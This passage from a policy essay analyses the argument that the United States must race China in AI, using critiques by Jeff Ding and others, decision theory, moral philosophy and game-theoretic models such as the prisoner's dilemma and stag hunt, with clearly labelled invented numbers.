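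Their argument depends on the claim that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. They cite Werner for this claim, so the two works aren't independent support for the loop. Werner reasoned about how a frightened government would behave and had little evidence of how the Chinese government actually behaves.

The critics also have to explain why the loop has been so slow. By October 2026, Chinese leaders had faced broad chip controls for four years and heard a lot of American talk about winning. If the controls and the talk strongly provoke them, they should have been racing by then, but Rendall and colleagues think they probably weren't.

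One possible explanation is that Chinese leaders never accepted the dominance claim. According to Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Chinese policymakers see AI as more like electricity than a nuclear weapon. A government that thinks this way has less to fear from coming second. The danger would then be that Americans eventually convince Chinese leaders of the dominance claim. This position is coherent, but it implies that r is small now and could become large later, which is hard to test in advance.

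Transformer reports one sign of an effect inside China. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This single remark is more about weakening caution than increasing speed, but it suggests that American language can affect arguments among Chinese experts.

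### More than two futures

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, criticized Anthropic's *2028* paper about two weeks after it was published. His ChinAI article, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, listed seven assumptions that he considered unfounded. The fourth was that the paper's two scenarios are the only ones, which he called a false dichotomy.

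Ding worries about AI surveillance, but he thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI. People once expected the internet to make countries democratic, but it didn't do so in China, Russia or Iran. He thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake in the other direction by assuming that a technology carries the politics of the country that makes it.

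He also doubts that countries can choose between a purely American AI and a purely Chinese one. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It previously offered a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship. When businesses mix American and Chinese components like this, it is hard to say which country's AI has won.

Anthropic assumes that the next two years or so will settle the contest. Ding expects AI, like electricity, to take a decade or longer to change the balance of power, because companies and armies have to reorganise before they can make much use of it. He argues that the drawbacks of export controls matter more over that length of time, since the controls may push China to make its own advanced chips and build supply chains that America can't cut off.

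Ding is less convincing when he jokes that human-level AI is always two years away. A few months later, Amodei reported that AI was greatly speeding up its own development. But Ding's point about adoption doesn't depend on slow progress in the models, because a laboratory can improve a model in weeks while an army is still working out how to use the previous one.

Ding doesn't describe any other futures himself, though he says in a footnote that doing so would be useful if he had unlimited time. Other writers have suggested some. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers and technology companies that expect a multipolar world and are trying to build AI outside the rivalry between the United States and China. A Lawfare article argues that the first company to sell an AI product may not keep its market, because AI has few network effects (the advantages a product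 gains from having many users). Tegmark's world of tool AI is a third possibility.

Rendall and colleagues raise a grimmer possibility, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could give power to dictators inside America. The winner of the contest would then no longer be a democracy, an outcome the two-way choice leaves out.

Anthropic could fairly reply that it can compare two chip policies without listing every possible future. The false dichotomy is a bigger problem for the larger conclusion that democracies must lead, because that conclusion depends on ruling out the other futures.

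### Who told Washington there was a race

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China. They traced the story over the years and looked at which policies it served. Liu based much of her article for Transformer on the paper, drawing on advertisements, industry documents and congressional testimony, and added interviews with China specialists.

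She found companies using the story to ask for quite different things:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.
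- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

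Companies have used the story of an AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that America stays ahead, while the chipmaker Nvidia has called the controls misguided and said that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Politicians of both parties have adopted the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China or winning against it, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and that the actual race is among mostly American companies.

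The historical method can show who made the argument and what they wanted, but not how much the argument changed any decision. The story also came from people with no commercial interest in it. Liu dates American fears to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. She also traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to officials and researchers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. She accepts that some advocates are sincere, and discloses that Transformer's main funder also financed two of the research centres she considers influential. Hashim, one of her co-authors on the paper, edits Transformer, so the article and the paper are not independent.

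None of this makes the story false. A company that sells burglar alarms may be right that burglaries are rising, but its interest in selling alarms makes its claim less informative. If OpenAI would warn of a Chinese race whether or not there was one, its warning shouldn't change a listener's estimate, and the listener needs evidence about China instead. The same applies when Chinese officials deny that they are racing, since they would have reason to deny it either way.

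Describing AI as a race can help create one, largely regardless of the speaker's motives. Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day published a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". A Chinese official who saw it could not tell whether Wang feared China or wanted contracts, and might prepare for the worst in either case. The speakers may also come to believe their own slogans, which Merton called self-hypnosis through propaganda. Jervis noted that restraint becomes especially hard for states when a military-industrial complex presses for more arms, even if neither state wants to expand.

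### A rival with its own reasons

Defenders of the premise reply that restraint may calm a frightened rival but won't calm one that has already decided to seek the lead. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that the 2017 Chinese plan called on the country to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in AI and named a lack of high-end chips as a weakness. The broad American chip controls came five years after the plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that in October 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. If American fears began with the Chinese plan, as Liu's chronology suggests, the loop may have started in Beijing. In Jervis's terms, defenders think the deterrence model fits China better than the spiral model.

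Like the chip fund of 2014, these documents are good evidence that b is large but provide little evidence about r. They also don't show why China wanted the lead. America wants to lead in AI too, and many Americans would be offended if a foreigner took that as proof of a plan to dominate the world.

A second reply is that keeping quiet wouldn't help for long. If AI does become powerful enough to decide who rules, Chinese leaders will be able to see that from what the models can do, without reading American essays. This is a serious problem for Werner's argument, which relies heavily on what Americans say. It is less of a problem for Tegmark's, because he wants America to stop building the systems that would frighten China.

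Defenders can also accept that the loop exists and still favor seeking the lead. In the invented example, American restraint brings China's effort down from 80 to 60. If 60 would still be enough for China to dominate a country that had held back, America would have slowed the race but lost it. To answer this, critics have to show not only that r is positive, but also that China would slow down enough or that America could survive coming second.

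Some of what they recommend is worth doing even if China doesn't respond. Sharing American safety research with China could reduce the chance that a Chinese lab lost control of its AI, even if China was racing as fast as it could. Tegmark's safety standards would have a bigger downside then, because they would stop American companies from building the most powerful systems while Chinese companies kept building them.

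## When "if we don't, they will" is a good reason

Someone who says "if we don't, they will" is making a claim about how likely the rival is to dominate if the democracy holds back. Whether the democracy should race also depends on how likely the rival is to dominate if the democracy does race. If both chances were 50%, racing would not reduce the risk that the rival dominates.

Racing also has dangers of its own, such as a war between the powers or an AI that escapes its makers' control. Leaving aside money and any value in the democracy's own dominance, it should race only if

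P(A | hold back) − P(A | race) > w × [P(K | race) − P(K | hold back)].

A is the outcome in which the autocracy dominates, K is a catastrophe, and the upright bar means "given that". The weight w is how bad a catastrophe is compared with the autocracy's dominance, so w is 1 if they are equally bad. The left side is the protection that racing gives, and the right side is the danger it adds. If a politician proves that China would certainly dominate a passive America, that settles only one of the four chances.

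Mateusz points out that a country can come out of an arms race with more power over its rival than it had at the start and still be worse off in absolute terms.

If the rival can't dominate without racing, its chance of dominating a democracy that holds back is the product of two others:

P(A | hold back) = P(rival races | hold back) × P(A | rival races, democracy holds back).

The same holds with "race" in place of "hold back". The independence claim is that the rival is equally likely to race in both versions. The dominance claim is about how much the rival gains by getting ahead.

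### An illustration

The numbers below are invented, and nobody should read them as estimates about China.

- If the rival races and the democracy holds back, the rival dominates with a chance of 60%.
- If both race, the rival dominates with a chance of 25%.
- If the rival doesn't race, it never dominates.
- Catastrophe has a chance of 20% if both race and 5% otherwise.

Suppose an unresponsive rival has a 90% chance of racing whatever the democracy does, while a responsive rival has a 90% chance of racing if the democracy races but only a 40% chance if the democracy holds back.

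| Rival | Democracy | Rival dominates | Catastrophe | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | Holds back | 54% | 5% | 59% |
| Unresponsive | Races | 22.5% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Responsive | Holds back | 24% | 5% | 29% |
| Responsive | Races | 22.5% | 18.5% | 41% |

The 54% is 90% of 60%, the 24% is 40% of 60%, and the 22.5% is 90% of 25%. If the democracy races, there is a 90% chance of a two-sided race, which carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the risk stays at 5%. The overall risk is therefore 18.5%. The last column assumes that the two disasters can't both happen.

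Racing against the unresponsive rival cuts the chance of being dominated by 31.5 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 13.5. That is worth doing unless a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the rival's dominance, which it might be if it meant human extinction. If the rival is responsive, racing adds the same risk of catastrophe but cuts the chance of being dominated by only 1.5 points, so it is worth doing only if the rival's dominance is more than nine times as bad as a catastrophe.

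The responsive rival still has nearly a one in four chance of dominating a democracy that holds back, so a warning about it would be fair. But racing does very little to reduce that danger.

Suppose from here on that the two disasters are equally bad. The democracy's best choice then depends on how likely the rival is to race if the democracy holds back. The democracy should race only if that likelihood is above 60%. Below 37.5%, racing even makes the rival's dominance more likely, because it provokes the rival into racing more often than it defeats a racing rival.

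Changing the other numbers can also reverse the result. Racing against the responsive rival would be worthwhile if a two-sided race had less than about a 7% chance of ending in catastrophe. It would also be worthwhile if the rival had more than a 90% chance of dominating a democracy that held back, or if racing cut the rival's chance of dominating to below about 12% instead of 25%. Against the unresponsive rival, holding back would be better if a two-sided race had more than a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Tegmark expects the AI to escape control whichever side builds it, so he would presumably put the chance above 40%. He can therefore oppose racing even if China would race regardless.

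The example favors restraint by assuming that a rival racing alone brings the same 5% risk of catastrophe as nobody racing. Anthropic, however, thinks Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. If a rival racing alone also brought a 20% risk, racing against the unresponsive rival would add no danger, and the tipping point would fall from 60% to 48%. Holding back would still be better against the responsive rival, at 35% versus 41%.

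A government may not know which kind of rival it faces. If these were its only two options, it should race whenever it thought the rival was more than 40% likely to be unresponsive. So anyone who worries, as Vance does, that China might not pause also needs some idea of how likely that is and how much racing would add to the danger.

### "Whatever they do, we do better by racing"

A shorter argument seems to make these estimates unnecessary. In the example, if the rival races, the democracy has a 65% chance of one disaster or the other if it holds back and 45% if it races. If the rival doesn't race, the chance is 5% whether or not the democracy races. Racing is better in one case and no worse in the other, so it seems the democracy should race without asking how the rival would respond.

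Yet against the responsive rival, the democracy has a 29% chance of disaster if it holds back and a 41% chance if it races. The short argument goes wrong because it assumes the rival will behave the same way whichever option the democracy chooses.

Decision theorists call this kind of argument dominance reasoning, which favors an option because it is better than another in every possible state of the world. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study, but he overlooks that studying affects whether he passes.

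The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed the error in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, under the heading "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example was the argument that a country should give up its nuclear weapons whether war or peace is coming, because war would be less terrible without them and peace would be better. The argument fails because nuclear weapons might deter a war.

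Titelbaum puts numbers on the example. The country's rival will follow its lead, so either both have nuclear weapons or neither does. War is worth −100 with nuclear weapons and −50 without them, while peace is worth 0 with them and 50 without. A believer in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. The expected values are then

arming: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

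disarming: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

Arming is better if it deters war enough, even though disarming would be better in war and better in peace. Someone who doubted deterrence could estimate the chances of war differently and conclude that disarming is better, but they would still have to estimate how likely war is under each choice.

In a passage quoted in *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), Jeffrey wrote that the short argument needs an extra premise to be valid, that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". Applied to AI, that premise is the independence claim, that American racing doesn't make Chinese racing more likely. Anyone who argues that America does better by racing, whatever China does, has already assumed this claim, so they can't use the argument to support it.

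The premise can be true even if the rival pays close attention. According to *Commonplaces and Comments 5*, a supporter of disarmament could admit that nuclear weapons deter deliberate wars but reply that they make accidental ones more likely by about as much, leaving the total chance of war unchanged. An advocate of racing could similarly argue that American restraint in AI might calm fearful Chinese leaders but also tempt them with a better chance of overtaking. If the two effects cancelled out, China would be as likely to race as before. If the temptation was stronger, restraint would make a Chinese race more likely, and the case for racing would be better than in the top half of the table.

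Jeffrey's own remedy, which *Decision* restates, was to judge each option by the results one expects given that one chooses it. The rule requires care, because two things can go together without one causing the other. Jeffrey discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1959 suggestion that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop bronchial cancer. If Fisher were right, quitting would give a smoker evidence that he lacked the gene but would do nothing for his health.

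The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose American governments tend to speed up AI development when their spies report that China is speeding up. The historical record would then show the two countries speeding up and slowing down together, even if Chinese leaders ignored America entirely. Someone who estimated the 90% and the 40% from that record would wrongly conclude that American restraint makes China less likely to race. The 40% has to be the chance that China would race if America held back and everything that had already happened in China stayed the same.

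### "Someone else will" as an excuse

People used the same argument to defend other dangerous work long before AI. Christensen writes in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that Prince Charles allegedly defended an appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. The former foreign secretary Philip Hammond made a similar argument. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, because the seller claims that the sale leaves the victims no worse off.

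The standard philosophical example of this argument comes from a 1973 essay by Bernard Williams, abridged as *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the man who would get the job instead has no scruples and would push the research harder.

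Utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences for everyone, seem bound to tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked an important idea, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), he objected to the way utilitarians think about the choice. He didn't say they must get George's case wrong.

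Jonathan Glover sided with the utilitarians two years later in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", an essay reprinted in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He agreed that consequences should decide whether an act is right, but he distrusted people who claimed that their choice had none. He observed that someone else is always willing to be a hired killer or a torturer, so the excuse would cover almost any crime.

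Glover's own example was a scientist considering a job in chemical weapons research. If the scientist refuses, somebody else will do the work, but refusing leaves the scientist free to do something more useful and to campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Colleagues may also think a little less of weapons research when someone they respect turns it down. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of life. He admitted that these reasons might not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects to refuse.

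Williams was more sceptical about such side effects, because few people would hear what George decided and those who did had probably made up their minds already. That is plausible for George, but he is a poor model for the United States. Every other government can watch what the United States decides about AI, so it can't assume that its choice will leave theirs unchanged.

Glover also described "spirals", in which the effect of a choice on other people keeps repeating. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. He warned that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. The warning also applies to arms races, which can work the same way. A government might increase spending modestly, see no reaction, and wrongly conclude that the next increase will be just as harmless.

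George's case differs from a race in another way. The laboratory has only one vacancy, so if George takes the job, the eager chemist can't. America and China can both build advanced AI at the same time. If America races, it usually adds a second dangerous programme to the first. It replaces Chinese work only where it takes something scarce, such as chips or engineers, that China would otherwise have used.

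Even a single vacancy is more complicated than George's colleague suggests. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, starts with what he calls the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker with the person who would otherwise have had the job. He then points out that this person takes another job, which somebody else would have had, and so on along a chain of replacements. The eager chemist might move to another laboratory and work just as eagerly on weapons there. Likewise, a careful AI company that enters the market to keep a reckless one from leading doesn't put the reckless one out of business.

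A company might say instead that it does speed up the race, but only by a tiny amount. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, they return the next week and each take a single bean from every plate. No bandit has done any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when small contributions add up, each contributor is responsible for a share of the total. If a hundred AI companies each take one day from the world's safety researchers, the researchers lose more than three months.

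Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that the inconsequence argument will often fail because what an arms sale expresses can also hurt the victims. One country's weapons may only replace another's, but a second seller adds to the harm done by what the sales express.

Some people would refuse George's job whatever the consequences. Glover named their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a simple brave person could let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover replied that other people may suffer because someone wants to avoid doing wrong himself. He added that we can admire someone's character and still think that what they did was a mistake.

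His reply has more force against a government than against George. George gives up his own salary when he refuses, though his family suffers too. A government that refused to race purely to keep its hands clean would risk the freedom of millions of citizens who might not share its scruples.

But Williams's idea belongs in the calculation even for governments. If people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, a catastrophe that America helped to cause counts for more than domination it only failed to prevent, which raises w. In the example, if w is above about 2.3, the democracy should hold back even when facing the unresponsive rival. Glover would resist this adjustment, since he doubted that causing a bad result is morally different from knowingly letting it happen.

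### If the rival reasons the same way

A Chinese official can make the same argument with the countries swapped. The official would say that America will build very powerful AI whatever China does, that the leading country will be able to dominate the others, and that American dominance would be a disaster for China, so China must lead.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes this pattern in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He writes that every participant, whether a company or a country, believes that intelligence brings power and that it would be the best steward of that power. He argues that nobody has to build superhuman AI, because a handful of companies make the specialised chips it needs and governments could use that supply chain to enforce limits on computing power.

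An American might answer that the two versions aren't equal because a democracy would use the power better, which is step 3 of the original argument. This may well be true, but Chinese leaders will act on their own opinion of American power, so being right about step 3 won't protect America from a China that reasons the same way.

Suppose both governments accept the argument and the invented numbers apply equally to each. Both then race, and each has a 25% chance of falling under the other's dominance and a 20% chance of sharing in a catastrophe. If neither raced, the only danger would be the 5% risk of catastrophe. Following an argument meant to reduce the risk of disaster has therefore raised each government's risk from 5% to 45%.

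The argument isn't necessarily bad just because everybody would be better off if nobody used it. Glover rejected replies that ask "what if everyone did that?" He noted that a state in a nuclear standoff that ignored how other states would react might disarm and be destroyed because it was the only one that did. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts about what others are doing. "What if every country held back?" then becomes "what if every country held back when its rival was going to race?", which is much less attractive. So the symmetry doesn't prove that either government has made a mistake. Game theory deals with whether two sensible governments could escape from such a position.

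But the symmetry creates a problem for the independence claim. If Chinese leaders find the argument persuasive, they race because they expect America to. Their effort then depends on America, unless nothing America could do would change their expectation. If they don't find it persuasive, they may still race for reasons of their own, but Americans need evidence of those reasons. Neither the argument itself nor the speed of China's programme alone provides that evidence, since China may build as fast out of fear as out of ambition.

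### Where the argument succeeds

"If we don't, they will" is a good reason to race when the rival would probably race anyway, racing would greatly reduce the rival's chance of dominating, and that reduction is worth the added risk of catastrophe. A government with good evidence for all three would be right to race against the unresponsive rival in the example.

The argument might justify a company staying in business, but it isn't a case against regulation, because a law can bind the company's domestic competitors too.

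Governments also have a third option, which is to hold back at first, watch the rival, and start racing only if the rival does. Suppose that starting late leaves the rival with a 35% chance of dominating, compared with 25% if the democracy races from the start and 60% if it never races. Suppose also that a late race carries the same 20% risk of catastrophe as an early one. The chance of either rival dominance or catastrophe is then 50% against the unresponsive rival and 25% against the responsive one.

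Racing at once is still better against a rival known to be unresponsive, with a 41% chance of disaster. But if the government thinks the two kinds of rival are equally likely, its chance of disaster is 44% if it holds back permanently, 41% if it races at once and 37.5% if it watches and responds. So showing that racing is better than permanent restraint may not be enough to justify racing now.

Watching works only if the democracy can see the rival start in time. If a late start left the rival with more than about a 40% chance of dominating, racing at once would again be the best choice for the undecided government. Someone who agrees with Brose that even a small gap in AI might become permanent will think a late start nearly hopeless, while someone who agrees with Ding that armies take years to absorb a new technology will think there is time to watch first.

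## What game theory says about whether a race is unavoidable

Two governments can each reason sensibly and still end up with a result neither wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard games for this situation. The games are similar, but sensible players always race in the prisoner's dilemma and may not race in the stag hunt.

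Suppose America and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between racing and holding back (developing AI more slowly and carefully). The invented numbers below show how good each result is for each country, with America's number first.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| America races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

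If China holds back, America gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, America gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better for America either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by both holding back. This dominance reasoning is sound here because neither side can react to the other, but it goes wrong when one side's choice influences the other's.

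The stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| America races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now America does better by holding back if China holds back (6 against 5) and by racing if China races (3 against 1). This game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, both sides holding back and both racing, in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer the one where they hold back, but each needs to trust the other to hold back too.

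The stag hunt table is the prisoner's dilemma table with 2 points taken off every result where either country races. Those 2 points could represent the expected harm from a catastrophe that would hit both countries, such as losing control of AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains only 1 point by racing against a restrained rival, so any shared loss of more than 1 point turns the game into a stag hunt.

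Anyone who accepts the inevitability premise is in effect treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If China will race whatever America does, then racing must be China's best choice whether or not America races. In a stag hunt, China's best choice depends on what it expects America to do, so the claim that China will race regardless is false.

The independence claim could also be true in a game called deadlock, in which China would rather have both countries race than both hold back. Diplomacy would then be less likely to work, because China would reject an enforceable agreement to hold back, whereas both countries would welcome one in a prisoner's dilemma. People who stress China's own ambitions may be describing deadlock.

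A prisoner's dilemma is easy to produce by assuming the right payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does so with a formula that defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula does not include catastrophe, so under it a state that pauses alone always loses.

### When a shared danger changes the game

Formal work on AI races largely starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which takes the race for granted and examines how careful the racers would be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, examines whether countries would race at all.

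In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. Each chooses normal or accelerated development. If both choose the same, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

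A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B. Leaving catastrophe aside, it therefore gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Both tables above use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, so the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The prisoner's dilemma table uses c = 1, and the stag hunt table uses c = 3.

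The same payoffs show how much trust a country needs. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

With a gain of 2 and a cost of 3, a government should hold back only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will too. If the cost were 20, it would need to be only 10% sure. The dominance claim implies a higher threshold, because the gain (A − B) is very large if the winner can dominate.

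AGI is certain to arrive in this model, so the build claim is true by assumption, but both countries may still hold back if c is large enough. So even someone who is sure that AGI is coming has to make a claim about how dangerous it is before concluding that a race is unavoidable.

Restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose again every year. Abraham and colleagues consider a deal in which both develop AGI at the normal pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Using the numbers in the first table, suppose that AGI has a chance a of arriving in any year and that AI earns both countries the same in the meantime. A country that keeps to the deal expects 6. One that cheats expects 7 if AGI arrives that year and 5 if it arrives later, because by then both are racing. Cheating is worse if

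7a + 5(1 − a) < 6,

which is true whenever a is below 50%. So the deal holds if AGI is unlikely to arrive within the year and each country would notice the other cheating before the year was out. If AGI is very close, or cheating takes years to discover, the temptation returns.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repetition. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which America and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first. But Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time.

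### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman critique the argument for racing by accepting its assumptions and asking what else follows from them. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

A rival that expected America's lead in AI to end its nuclear deterrent might go to war to prevent it. America could avoid that danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. America could also try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think that is nearly impossible for a project that large. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

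The AI would also have to improve extremely fast, since otherwise other countries could keep up or intervene. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, and losing control of an AI stronger than every army would be as bad as losing to China. Even if America kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that democracy would survive.

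Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the last two payoffs in an order that fits a trust dilemma only if the second player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will. They therefore argue that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

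The 11% depends on payoffs chosen for illustration. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The reasons given for a low value are good if the decisive advantage is real and nobody knows how to control the AI. A government confident of its engineers and its secrecy would choose a higher value.

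Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which building superintelligence is the sensible choice. America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival then builds. Changing its decision requires lowering the 20% to below 10%, which is the purpose of checks.

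They borrow from arms control research the idea that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing secrets that would help an enemy. They argue that general AI is a poor candidate for such inspections, because its civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy. A superintelligence project is a better candidate, because it would need enormous data centres that others could see. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

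### Once the race has started

Some defenders of racing think no agreement could last, however dangerous AI was. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that the temptation to break out of a treaty and sprint for superintelligence would be too great. It also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who objects to comparisons with nuclear deterrence because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. The loser could not retaliate, so Ash thinks a country would hold back only if it put the chance of doom well above 50%.

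The post answers with a simple model in which nothing happens if neither side builds. A side that builds alone wins unless it loses control. Building alone is then worse than a mutual pause if

chance of doom > W / (W + D),

where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the tipping point is 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%.

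This formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, so fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise the amount of trust a country needs, so Ash's worry still matters in a stag hunt. Suppose doom has a 20% chance and is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a country should hold back when it is more than 44% sure its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be more than 71% sure.

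Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further, arguing that a worse catastrophe wouldn't deter countries that are already racing. In the stag hunt table, if China races, America gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. A worse catastrophe would lower both numbers equally, so racing would still be 2 points better. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It creates a "suicide region", in which both sides go ahead although each expects to be worse off for it, and the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

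This is consistent with RAND's result, because Abraham and colleagues describe two countries deciding whether to start, while Tan describes two that already expect each other to accelerate. Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing and that the danger is the same whichever side goes first. If two hurried programmes were more dangerous than one, America could reduce the risk by dropping out, and the danger would no longer cancel out when comparing that choice with racing. Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, so that coming second is less disastrous.

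Racers may also be able to slow down gradually. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and it grows as the gap widens. When the danger is low, the firms keep racing. When it is high, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects.

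Fudenberg and Koh built their model for companies but think it might apply to America and China. The model depends on each side seeing what the other has. Pacing becomes harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The players in Tan's model make one irreversible decision to deploy, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause and start again. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether superintelligence would arrive in one jump.

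### Whether a bigger lead buys safety

Anthropic hopes that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give America time for safety work. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues offers a way to test that idea.

Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a rival's safe success is as good as the team's own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

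Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up.
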